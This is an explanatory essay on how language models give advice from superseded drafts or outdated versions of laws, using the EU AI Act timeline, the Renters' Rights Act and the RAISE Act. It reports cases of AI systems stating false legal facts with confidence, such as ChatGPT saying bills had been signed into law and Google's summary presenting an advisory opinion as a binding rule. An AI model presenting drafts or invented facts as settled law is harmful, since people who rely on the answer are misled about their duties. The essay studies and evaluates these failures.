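# When AI models give compliance advice from superseded drafts of laws and policies

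## How a proposal becomes law and how a model comes to answer questions about it

Language models are computer programs that learn to write by processing very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. People use them to find out what a law requires of a business, how a tax rule treats a payment or what a medical guideline recommends. Rules like these change. A legislature publishes a proposal, amends it, adopts it, corrects it and some years later replaces it, and most of those texts stay online. So a model can recall a genuine text of a rule quite accurately and still give bad advice, because a different version decides the case. The version that decides is the *governing version*, usually the one that applied when the relevant events took place. An answer that relies on some other real version is a *version error*. (Inventing a statute or a court case that never existed is a different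 failure.)

The European Union's AI Act is a good example because it changed several times in public. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Many of the EU's rules concern two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone systems that do sensitive work in fields such as hiring, education or biometrics. Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, fall under Annex I.

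Suppose a company asks when a high-risk AI system must comply with the EU AI Act. The correct answer has changed twice since 2021, and official and reputable documents contain many other answers.

### One question and its answers

EU laws of this kind start as a proposal written by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on a position and then negotiate until they agree on one text. Until they adopt that text, any proposal, amendment or provisional agreement is a *draft*.

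The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 85 of the draft, which follows the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, set the start at "[24 months following the entering into force of the Regulation]". The square brackets mark a placeholder for a calendar date. In the financial statement at the end of the same file, the Commission expected the regulation to be fully applicable a year and a half after adoption. Anyone who mistook the document for law could take either figure as the rule.

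The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology kept by European Sources Online. Parliament passed its amendments by 499 votes to 28, but they still had to be negotiated. The next entry in the procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records that the matter went back to committee for talks with the other institutions. The Commission's text gave a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, while Parliament wanted 72 hours, and neither limit was binding in June 2023. Late that year, as negotiators prepared for their fifth three-way meeting, the Council of the EU (2023) still listed "entry into force" as a point to discuss.

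Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the text appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July. Until then, even careful observers had to estimate when the rules would take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), from March, put entry into force in May or June and the first prohibitions in December 2024. It correctly placed the prohibitions six months after entry into force, but the text was published later than predicted, so they started on 2 February 2025.

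The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after publication, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The original wording of Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set the Act to apply in general from 2 August 2026, and the rules for systems built into products from 2 August 2027.

That answer held for almost two years. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission initially wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it decided that the necessary technical standards were available, rather than on a fixed date. The delay could last at most 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Sixteen months after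 2 August 2026 is 2 December 2027, the same date that the final law set for stand-alone systems. Someone who mistook the proposal for law might therefore give the correct date today but base it on a rule that was never enacted.

Parliament and Council rejected the conditional mechanism in favour of fixed dates. On 13 May 2026 the ambassadors of the member states confirmed a compromise text, which officials still described as a "draft Regulation" in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Although the institutions had agreed on a delay that spring, the law in force still set a deadline of 2 August for a company with a stand-alone hiring tool.

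According to the Official Journal text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July. It entered into force on the third day after publication, 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed.

| Stage | Date | Legal effect | Correct answer at that date |
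|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | None (draft) | No duty yet; the draft had 24 months after entry into force |
| Parliament's amendments | 14 June 2023 | None (negotiating position) | No duty yet |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act | Published 12 July 2024, in force 1 August 2024 | Law | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 if built into a product |
| Amending proposal | 19 November 2025 | None (draft) | Unchanged |
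| Provisional agreement | Confirmed 13 May 2026 | None (draft) | Unchanged |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Published 24 July 2026, in force 27 July 2026 | Law, amending the AI Act | 2 December 2027 if stand-alone; 2 August 2028 if built into a product |

The last row has exceptions. A system already on the market before its date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Machinery is now handled separately, under requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The delay covers only part of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) warned businesses that most of the transparency duties would still start on 2 August 2026.

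Readers can also get the date wrong when they have the amended text. The second sentence of the current Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, is still "It shall apply from 2 August 2026." The new dates for high-risk systems appear further down, in exception (c), so a person or program that stops reading after two sentences will miss them.

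### What each legal step changes

*Adoption* is the moment when Parliament and the Council have both approved the same words. For the 2026 amendment, the last step was the Council's approval on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that once the Council approves Parliament's position, the act is adopted in Parliament's wording. Adoption settles the content, so it is the first point at which a draft can be checked against the final text, and drafts are often poor guides to it. For example, providers with systems already on the market get extra time to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. By Cuatrecasas' account, the Commission and the Council wanted that extra time to end on 2 February 2027, and Parliament wanted it to end on 2 November 2026. The adopted date is 2 December 2026, which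 none of the three had proposed.

*Publication* makes the text official. The text of the 2026 amendment that the European Parliament and Council (2026) signed on 8 July, before publication, has the final wording but a blank where the regulation's number should be. The Publications Office of the EU notes that only the online edition of the Official Journal is legally binding. However, not everything in the Official Journal is law. Its L series carries legislation, while its C series carries, among other things, Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act. Both series appear on the same website in much the same typeface.

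A law is *in force* once it legally exists. The *application date* is when people must start obeying a particular duty, and one law can have many such dates. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but its main high-risk duties do not apply until the end of 2027. Telling the company that the AI Act is in force would therefore be accurate but would not properly answer its question.

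An *amendment* changes an existing law. The 2026 amending regulation is mostly a list of editing instructions, such as "point (c) is replaced by the following", and makes little sense without the 2024 text. The 2024 text poses a worse problem because it makes sense alone and doesn't show that it has been amended. *Repeal* ends a law, usually when a new one replaces it. Repealed and amended rules are both *superseded*, as are drafts that a later text has replaced. A superseded law may still govern events from the period when it applied. Legislation can also be slow to update its references to other laws. The AI Act's list of product laws cited a 2006 machinery directive, although the EU had adopted a regulation in 2023 to repeal and replace it, and the European Parliament and Council updated the reference only in 2026.

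A *corrigendum* is an official correction of an error in a published text. Corrigenda usually fix typos and linguistic errors, according to *Exploring a consolidated text*, a guide from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Under EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, a correction to a basic act takes the act's publication date instead of its own, so the corrected wording appears to have been there from the beginning. Two different texts of the same law can therefore carry the same date. A EUR-Lex search page refers to a version of the AI Act dated 12 July 2024, the day the Act was first published, which is also the date a correction would receive under this rule.

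That version is a *consolidated version*, the law with all its amendments and corrections worked in. It is the version most people want to read, but it has no legal effect and serves only as documentation, according to EUR-Lex. The binding text is in the original act and each amending act. Editors date a consolidated version by when the amending act starts to apply, or by when that act enters into force if it gives no other date. The current version of the AI Act is therefore dated 27 July 2026, according to the licence note in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Some of the provisions in it apply later, including the high-risk duties, which start in 2027 and 2028.

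### Article numbers, and the word "final"

Lawyers and models both refer to rules by article number, and the numbering changed between the 2021 proposal and the adopted Act. The final provisions were Articles 75 to 85 in the proposal. According to the table of contents in DATUREX's *AI Act*, they are Articles 102 to 113 in the adopted Act, and the old numbers now belong to other provisions.

| Subject | Proposal (2021) | Adopted Act |
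|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| Fines on companies | Article 71 | Article 99 |
| Systems already on the market | Article 83 | Article 111 |
| Evaluation and review | Article 84 | Article 112 |
| Entry into force and application | Article 85 | Article 113 |

Article 85 set the start date in the proposal, but it now gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority. Article 72 used to cover fines on the EU's own institutions. A citation from the draft will usually lead to a real article on another subject, so the error is easy to spot, but only for readers who look the article up. Some of the content changed along with the numbering. For breaches of most duties, the proposal set fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover. According to Eduverse, the Act's ceiling is 15 million euros or 3%.

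Amendments to an adopted law change the numbering much less. In 2026 legislators added Articles 4a, 60a and 75a to 75d without renumbering the existing articles. Mismatched article numbers in a model's answer are therefore mostly a sign that it relied on a draft, while a missing Article 4a is a sign that it relied on the adopted law as it stood before the 2026 amendments.

The official reference numbers also cause confusion because they label proposals "final". The 2021 proposal is COM(2021) 206 *final*, and the amending proposal of 2025 is COM(2025) 836 *final*. The word means only that the Commission has finished its own document, and Parliament and the Council can still amend it. In autumn 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) was collecting line-by-line comments on that year's "final" text, with a deadline of 26 October.

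At least one reader has mistaken the proposal for the law. Boucher, a blogger, could not work out which version of the recently passed Act was final, so he wrote to the European Commission's library. By his account, the library sent him to COM/2021/206 final. He posted the link, under a title that begins "Proposal for a", so that other people would find it through Google, and then explained why the Act disappointed him. This is one anecdote, and we have only his side of it, but he did more checking than most people would. His post is now another web page that presents the proposal as the law.

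The name "Digital Omnibus" similarly covers both the AI amendments, which are law, and a wider package that includes changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules. The wider package was still under negotiation when White & Case wrote about the AI amendments in the summer of 2026.

### How a model comes to have an answer

Language models learn from material like these texts and the commentary on them. In the main phase of *training*, software shows the model a passage and has it predict the next word, or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely, and repeats this across a very large collection of text, much of it from websites. The result is a set of numbers. The model may be able to recite a well-known passage, but it has no collection of dated documents to check. In later phases, developers train the model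 on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes how it responds to questions and how readily it expresses uncertainty.

A model can learn a rule's status only from the words it reads. Texts often state that status, as in "Proposal for a Regulation", but often they omit it or use misleading words. In December 2023, Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the drafts of the three institutions side by side and added a fourth column with an AI-generated "compromise" text in flawless legislative English. White & Case's alert on the amendment refers to it in one sentence as "the draft", although the amendment was already in force.

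Converting a document to plain text also removes its formatting. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows additions in green and deletions in red, which is useful for a human reader. Without the colours, Article 2(2) contains the words "shall appliesy", and Article 2(7) has the old exception and the new one in a single sentence, with nothing to show which is law.

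A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. If the cutoff is March 2026, the training text gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties and describes a proposal to delay them as under discussion, both of which were correct in March. If someone puts the company's question to this model in December 2026, it cannot get the new dates from its training, and unless its software supplies today's date, it may answer as if August had not passed. A model with a September 2026 cutoff has been trained on about two months' worth of pages that give the new dates, but also on two years' worth that give the old ones, since old text stays on the web when a law changes. That model may still answer with the old dates.

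A *closed-book* answer is one that a model gives from training alone, without documents or search. For the March model, the best possible closed-book answer includes a *currency warning*, which states how up to date the rule is known to be and what may have changed. It could give the dates of the 2024 Act, mention the pending proposal and tell the company to check whether it has passed.

The alternative is *retrieval*, which means finding documents for the model to use when it answers. A program turns the question into a search of either a fixed collection, such as a law firm's database, or the open web. It then pastes the handful of passages it finds into the model's input together with the question. This does not change the model's internal numbers, so the next person who asks without retrieval gets the closed-book answer again.

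Retrieval can supply a law newer than the training cutoff, so it solves the March model's problem if the search returns the right text. That depends on which copies a program can reach. According to Eduverse, EUR-Lex blocks visitors that are not ordinary web browsers, and Eduverse itself had to read the site's legal notice in an Internet Archive copy. A program that EUR-Lex blocks has to rely on copies from other sites. It may find ai-act-law.eu, which gives the dates of 2027 and 2028, or DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act*, which accurately reproduces the article as it stood before the amendment. The DATUREX page is labelled as text as of 12 July 2024, retrieved on 18 June 2026. A model that takes the label into account has reason to search again, but one that reads only the article will answer 2 August 2026 and cite the page as its source.

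## Five ways to give the wrong version of a rule

A model that gives the answer 2 August 2026 from an outdated copy of the AI Act makes one of five kinds of version error. The kind of error depends on the *relevant date*, which is the date of the events in question, or today if someone is asking what to do now. The Renters' Rights Act, a British law that stops landlords in England from evicting tenants without giving a reason (a "no-fault" eviction), can illustrate nearly all five kinds. According to the Law Society's *Renters' Rights Act*, Parliament received the Act as a bill in September 2024, it became law on 27 October 2025, and no-fault evictions ended on 1 May 2026.

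- *A draft taken as law.* The legislature had not adopted the text by the relevant date. Example: telling a tenant in June 2025 that no-fault evictions are illegal, because the bill would ban them.
- *Replaced or repealed text taken as current.* The text was once law, but a legislature has since replaced or repealed it, or a court has struck it down. Example: telling a tenant in June 2026 that no-fault evictions are still legal.
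- *Published text used without its official correction.* The text contains a mistake that its publisher has since corrected. Example: an official gazette prints an appeal deadline of 50 days where the legislature adopted 15, and a model goes on giving 50 after the correction.
- *Enacted text applied before its application date.* The legislature has passed the text, but the duty or right in question has not started. Example: telling a tenant in January 2026 that no-fault evictions are already illegal.
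- *Current text applied to earlier events.* The text is today's law, but the events happened under an older version. Example: telling someone whose landlord evicted them in 2023 that the eviction was illegal because the Act bans it.

Whether it is correct to say that no-fault evictions are illegal depends on the date. The claim is wrong in three of these examples, each for a different reason, but correct for a tenant who receives a notice today.

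Official pages don't always make a rule's status clear. The UK government's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* (2025) is dated ten days after the Act passed, but a notice at the top explains that the page contains information from when the Act was still a bill. A program that copies a passage from the middle of the page gets the word "Act" without the notice.

The newest text is not always the current one either. In 2024 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that updated the salary thresholds for overtime pay. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November, and the thresholds went back to their 2020 level of $684 a week, as SHRM's *DOL Files Notice to Appeal Court Ruling on 2024 Overtime Rule* reported. A model that relied on the latest published rule would then have given the wrong figure. AAIM, an employers' association, warns personnel managers in *When AI Doesn't Do What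 You Want* (2026) that AI will confidently name an overtime threshold that may be a year out of date, but it reports no test.

The error over corrections is supported more by logic than by reported cases. Official bodies correct and reissue faulty documents. For example, the UK Parliament (2025) issued revised explanatory notes to the Renters' Rights Bill "to correct an error in Annex A". But explanatory notes are not law, so a model that used the uncorrected ones would not be making this error.

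### A sister's claim in Thailand

Applying current text to earlier events can reverse the outcome of a case. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives an example from test questions built from Thai court decisions. A woman with social security insurance had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. Thailand's Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because siblings were not on the law's list of eligible heirs. An amendment added them the next year. A model given the older text agreed with the court, but the same model given the current text awarded the sister the money. It read the current text correctly, so nothing in its reasoning would have alerted a reader to the mistake.

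This error has many chances to occur. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the law as it stood in September 2026, and just over half cited a provision that had since changed. Many changes are harmless. In tests on 13 models, answers scored worse with the current text when the amendment had changed the rule, but not when it had changed only the wording. An answer that relies on an old text with the same meaning as the current one is still a version error by the definition used here, but it would not hurt anybody.

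*NitiBench+* also treats the law in force on the day of the judgment as the correct version. That may be wrong when the law changes between the events and the judgment, since courts often apply the law in force at the time of the events.

### What the French classification leaves out

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) presents a four-part classification for French tax law, focusing on retrieval systems and questions whose answers depend on a date.

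| Category in the French study | What goes wrong | Closest error in the list above |
|---|---|---|
| Current-law substitution | The system returns today's version whatever date the question concerns | Current text applied to earlier events |
| Future-law leakage | The system returns a version that is not yet in force for a question about the present | Enacted text applied before its application date |
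| Wrong-amendment resolution | The user asks for an article as it stood before a named law, and gets the current version or an arbitrary old one | Usually current text applied to earlier events |
| Multi-version confusion | The user asks to compare a rule before and after a reform, and the system finds only one version | None; this is really two questions, each with its own governing version |

The categories do not cover drafts. Cymbler and colleagues took their texts from the French government's official database, where each version of an article has a start date, an end date and a status such as in force, repealed or due to take effect later. Bills are not versions of an article in this sense, so a system that searches only these texts cannot mistake a bill for law. A model that answers from training or from the open web can make that mistake. The categories also omit official corrections.

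The four categories also leave out the case where a model answers a question about the current rule with old text, a natural mistake for a model with an early training cutoff. Cymbler and colleagues intend their umbrella term, "temporal misgrounding", to cover that kind of staleness, but they give it no category. Their experiment tested only current-law substitution, so the other three categories are so far reasoned predictions.

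### Invented law and advisory guidance

An answer with a version error would have been right on another date, or if a certain draft had passed. This distinguishes version errors from two other failures that look similar.

One way is to invent a rule. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes by legal AI systems, gives the example of a model that cites Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. The benchmark has a separate category for citing a real source that does not apply to the case or describing its content wrongly. Version errors fit this second category, but so do plain misreadings, so a count of the whole category would not show how many answers used the wrong version. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) uses a broader definition, which most version errors would meet. It counts an answer as hallucinated if it includes a false statement or wrongly asserts that a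 source supports a statement. A published "hallucination rate" can therefore include version errors without showing how many there are.

The other failure is presenting advice as a binding rule. In 2026, a Google search for Pennsylvania's rules on lawyers and AI could produce an AI-written summary saying that, as of August 2024, the state required lawyers to disclose AI use in all court submissions. Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* explains that no such statewide rule exists. Some Pennsylvania courtrooms have their own standing orders, and the state supreme court has a rule that covers only court personnel. The state also has Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200, in which two bar associations treat AI as a matter of lawyers' competence under existing rules, but the opinion is expressly "advisory only".

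Brian Alenduff, who maintains a tracker of legal AI rules, investigated the claim and believes it first appeared in a blog post by Paxton.ai, a legal AI vendor. One bullet point in the post reads "Mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions", and Google listed the post among its sources. Another site, Twinladder.ai, uses the same wording. Whichever site copied the other, anyone who searches later will find two pages that appear to confirm each other.

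The Pennsylvania answer was wrong about the legal rank of a source. No version of the opinion was ever binding, so the answer would have been wrong at any date. If Alenduff is correct, Google's system repeated what a vendor had written and did not make the rule up. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends that systems rank conflicting sources by their legal status. That would have worked here only if Google's system had compared the vendor's post with the opinion itself.

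### Why a version error is harder to catch

Looking up a citation will expose an invented case, but it may not expose an article that has since been replaced. The reader will find the article, often with exactly the words that the model quoted, and has to know or suspect that a later text exists before looking further.

Automatic checks have the same weakness. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examines a method that checks whether each cited provision exists by looking for it in a network of citations from court decisions. With a thin network, the method flagged 54 citations by one AI system, all of them to real articles. With better coverage, it identifies invented article numbers quite precisely. But a repealed article is "an outdated norm, not a fabricated one", and the method does not test whether a provision is outdated.

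A more ambitious approach is to have a second model check the first one's answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel tried this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), using internet technical standards because the standards' publisher records which document replaced which. For 48 replacements, they wrote answers that cited the old document after it had been replaced. Four models then checked the answers. Each model saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement.

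When the checkers also had a correct entry from the record of replacements, they caught nearly every error, though a simple lookup would have worked just as well. The researchers then deleted half of the links from the record, so it listed 24 of the replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Checking model | With the two documents only | With the incomplete record as well |
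|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the entry as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, let every model except Gemma catch most of the replaced documents that the record had made it miss. Either change also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues tested only the replacement of whole documents. Legislatures often amend only one article of a law, which is probably harder to spot.

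Court records are weak evidence of how common version errors are. By May 2026, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Of fifty entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, Charlotin labelled 39 as involving fabricated material and two as relying on repealed law.

In both repealed-law cases, the filing had other faults too, such as invented cases or false quotations. *How Adjudicators Can Handle AI Submissions That Include Hallucinations* (Schumacher, 2025) describes a similar submission by a worker to a workers' compensation tribunal in British Columbia, which cited something that was "not a current policy" alongside cases that did not exist or were irrelevant. A court has much less reason to look closely at a filing whose only fault is an outdated rule, so such filings may be more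 common than the database suggests.

### Reports of bills presented as law

The direct evidence of chatbots presenting bills as law is anecdotal. In May 2025 a user asked ChatGPT which bills introduced by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had become law. ChatGPT named two, one to cap credit card interest at 10% and one on the cost of geothermal permits, and said President Trump had signed both that year. Both bills were real, but neither had received a vote in the House. The user got a correct answer on the second try and the wrong one again on the third.

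Here the AI took a draft for law and also invented a signature. One person's three attempts show that the error can happen and that it can appear in one attempt but not another, but they do not show how often it happens. The case is also old by AI standards. Charlotin's database does not show the frequency either, because its label for outdated advice refers to repealed law, and a bill presented as law could just as well appear there as a "misrepresented" legal norm.

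### Advice given while a change is pending

Suppose a company asked in early June 2026 when its stand-alone hiring tool had to comply with the AI Act. Answering "December 2027" would have treated a draft as law, because the agreed delay had not yet been enacted, although it later was. After the Council's vote on 29 June, the same answer would have applied an enacted text too early until 27 July.

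A sensible adviser would be less strict than these definitions. By July, an adviser could reasonably tell the company to plan for December 2027, as long as the advice also gave the legal position. An answer can also avoid every version error and still be poor. "The deadline is 2 August" relied on the governing version, but because it didn't mention the agreement, it could have sent the company rushing to finish work whose deadline was about to be extended by 16 months.

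New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, is a harder case because Governor Kathy Hochul signed one text after agreeing to another. She signed the original on 19 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). That text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul and legislative leaders had already agreed to rewrite much of it, but lawmakers didn't introduce the amending bill until January, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

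Much of the coverage in December gave the agreed figures as if they were already law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) listed penalties of $1 million and $3 million, and the sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also gave $3 million for repeat violations. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* attributed the compromises to "the signed law", and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* referred to the "final text". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), however, said that the law would be "substantially rewritten next year".

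| When someone asks about penalties | Answer: $10 million and $30 million | Answer: $1 million and $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Correct for the enacted text | Draft taken as law |
| June 2026 | Replaced text taken as current | Correct, if the answer adds that enforcement starts in January 2027 |
| February 2027 | Replaced text taken as current | Correct |

In January 2026, then, a model that repeated the law firms and news sites instead of reading the signed bill would have been wrong. The amendments also changed the test for a large developer from computing power to annual revenue above $500 million. A company with huge training runs but modest revenue could therefore get the wrong answer about whether the heaviest duties apply to it.

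### Questions without a date

Many people leave out the date when they ask about a rule. France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022, according to Cymbler and colleagues. Someone who asks for "the rate" most likely wants 25%, but someone correcting their accounts for 2019 needs 31%.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends that a system give limited information and ask for specifics when a member of the public leaves out dates or other essentials. For the tax question, a model could answer 25%, add that this rate has applied since 2022, and ask whether the user means an earlier year. In the Thai case, it would have to ask before answering, because the sister's claim fails under one version and succeeds under the other. In other cases, a model can reasonably assume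 by default that an undated question is about today.

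## What training text contains and what a model learns from it

A model in training can't look for the date of a doubtful web page about the AI Act or check an official site, as a person could. Whether it learns which version is in force therefore depends on what information the pages contain and how often each version appears.

### How a rule loses its status on the way to a model

The path from a draft on a legislature's website to a model's wrong answer has six steps. Researchers have measured some of them, and the rest are inferences from how laws and training work.

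1. *Collections of training text include drafts.* This is documented. *Pile of Law* (2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text for training models, deliberately includes proposed US bills, as well as both proposed and final rules from the Federal Register, the US government's gazette.
2. *The text often has no status label.* This is partly documented. *MultiLegalPile* (2023), a 689-gigabyte collection in many languages, describes its contents by language, type of text, country, source and licence, but not by date or legal status. Even when a bill's title gives its status, training software cuts long documents into passages, and most passages of a long bill will not include the title.
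3. *Several versions of a document stay in.* This is measured for Wikipedia and inferred for law. Developers try to remove duplicates, but Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found many versions of the same articles in cleaned training text, including a pair that differed only in spacing. An amended law may differ from the old one by a few words, so both probably survive as well. If the software did treat them as duplicates, it would have no reason to keep the current one.
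4. *Article numbers persist or shift.* The laws themselves show this, but the effect on models is inferred. The 2026 amendment left the AI Act's start dates in Article 113, so the number gives no hint of the version. A model may also go on linking the start date to Article 85, its place in the 2021 draft.
5. *Comment stays online after the rule changes.* Examples are easy to find, but how many end up in training text is unknown. On 6 May 2026, Vranesevic Grbic, in *The Impact of the EU AI Act on the Use of AI-Powered Chatbots* (2026), told New York lawyers that the high-risk duties would become fully enforceable on 2 August. That was the law on that day. But the passage on deadlines doesn't mention the proposed delay, and the date of writing appears only at the top of the page. The article was also due to appear in a bar association journal, which would create another copy.
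6. *The model favours the version it has read most often.* Experiments on small models and simple facts partly support this. For law it is an inference.

### What a model learns from 100 pages

A toy example illustrates the last step. Suppose the training text has 100 undated pages that give the start date of the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Seventy give the old date, 2 August 2026, and thirty give the current one, 2 December 2027. All the pages use the same words up to the date, so a model can't tell which date will follow.

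For each page, the training software calculates a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the date on that page. If *p* is the probability of the old date, the average penalty over the 100 pages is

−0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.6, when *p* is 0.7. A model that gave the current date a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of about 3.2, and further training would push it back towards the 70:30 split. Training makes the model match this text, most of which is out of date.

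If the model's software always picks the most likely continuation, the model will give the old date every time, whether 70% of the pages contain that date or only 51% do.

Now suppose each page begins with the date it was written. Sixty of the pages that state the old date were written before 27 July 2026, when the amendment entered into force. The other ten were written later, by people who missed the change. All thirty pages that state the current date were written after the amendment.

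| Pages | Give 2 August 2026 | Give 2 December 2027 | Probability of the old date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, undated | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Written before 27 July 2026 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Written on or after 27 July 2026 | 10 | 30 | 25% |

A model trained on the dated pages can correctly answer a question dated December 2026, even though most of the pages are still wrong. If the question has no date, the model's best prediction is an average over both periods, 60% × 100% + 40% × 25%, which is again 70%.

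It also matters which date the label records. If the software downloaded all 100 pages in, say, September 2026 and labeled each with its download date, the dates would be nearly the same and the labels would be useless.

Dates alone do not solve the problem of drafts. A model that always relied on the newest page could have treated the agreed delay as law in June 2026. To prevent that, the page would also need a status label, such as "agreed but not adopted".

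Real training is more complicated than counting pages, but two experiments suggest it doesn't automatically favour the correct version. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in this test gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, more than its 50% share of the training text. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got only 44–49%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

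An outdated law is more like the consistent rule than like random errors, because it makes sense and many pages repeat it accurately. The comparison has limits, because in another of Krestnikov's tests models did favour the correct answer over a single consistent false rule, and nobody knows exactly which false rules this applies to.

Style also affects which text a model favours when texts conflict. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models prefer formal texts with few spelling mistakes and, more generally, texts with features that mark agreement with the majority. This preference might help a model discount a careless forum post, but it wouldn't help with a Commission proposal, which is as formal as the law that replaced it.

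### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single training cutoff for a model, but that date can mislead because, as the toy example shows, a model trained on the newest version of a text can still reproduce an older one. Cheng and colleagues therefore defined an *effective cutoff* for each source as the date of the version the model fits best. Their example was a taxpayer who uses a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, without realising that it has mostly learned the 2022 tax code.

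The example was hypothetical, but they tested the idea on Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted them. One model, RedPajama, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training text, but it predicted the mid-2019 versions best.

The cause was in the training text, where more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most had come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Even a 2023 edition of that archive contained article versions going back to 2016. Another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained old versions, because other websites had copied the articles.

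Repeating a chosen version of a text can also make a model fit that version better. The builders of one dataset, the Pile, included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it fitted that month's version best. Without the extra copies, the effective cutoff was earlier.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement from *Dated Data* on some newer models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. Llama 3.1 8B has training text up to December 2023 but best fitted the May 2019 version of Wikipedia. Across 13 models, the gap between these two dates averaged 2.71 years.

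Van Adrichem and colleagues count this gap as an error because they wanted to estimate when the training data ended. For a more accurate estimate, they gave models openings such as "In 2022 there" and looked for the first year after which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". On average, that year was within 0.85 years of the true end of the data. This method shows roughly how recent the newest training text is. The Wikipedia measure is less accurate for that purpose, but it may be more informative for someone asking about a law because it shows which version of a document the model has learned best.

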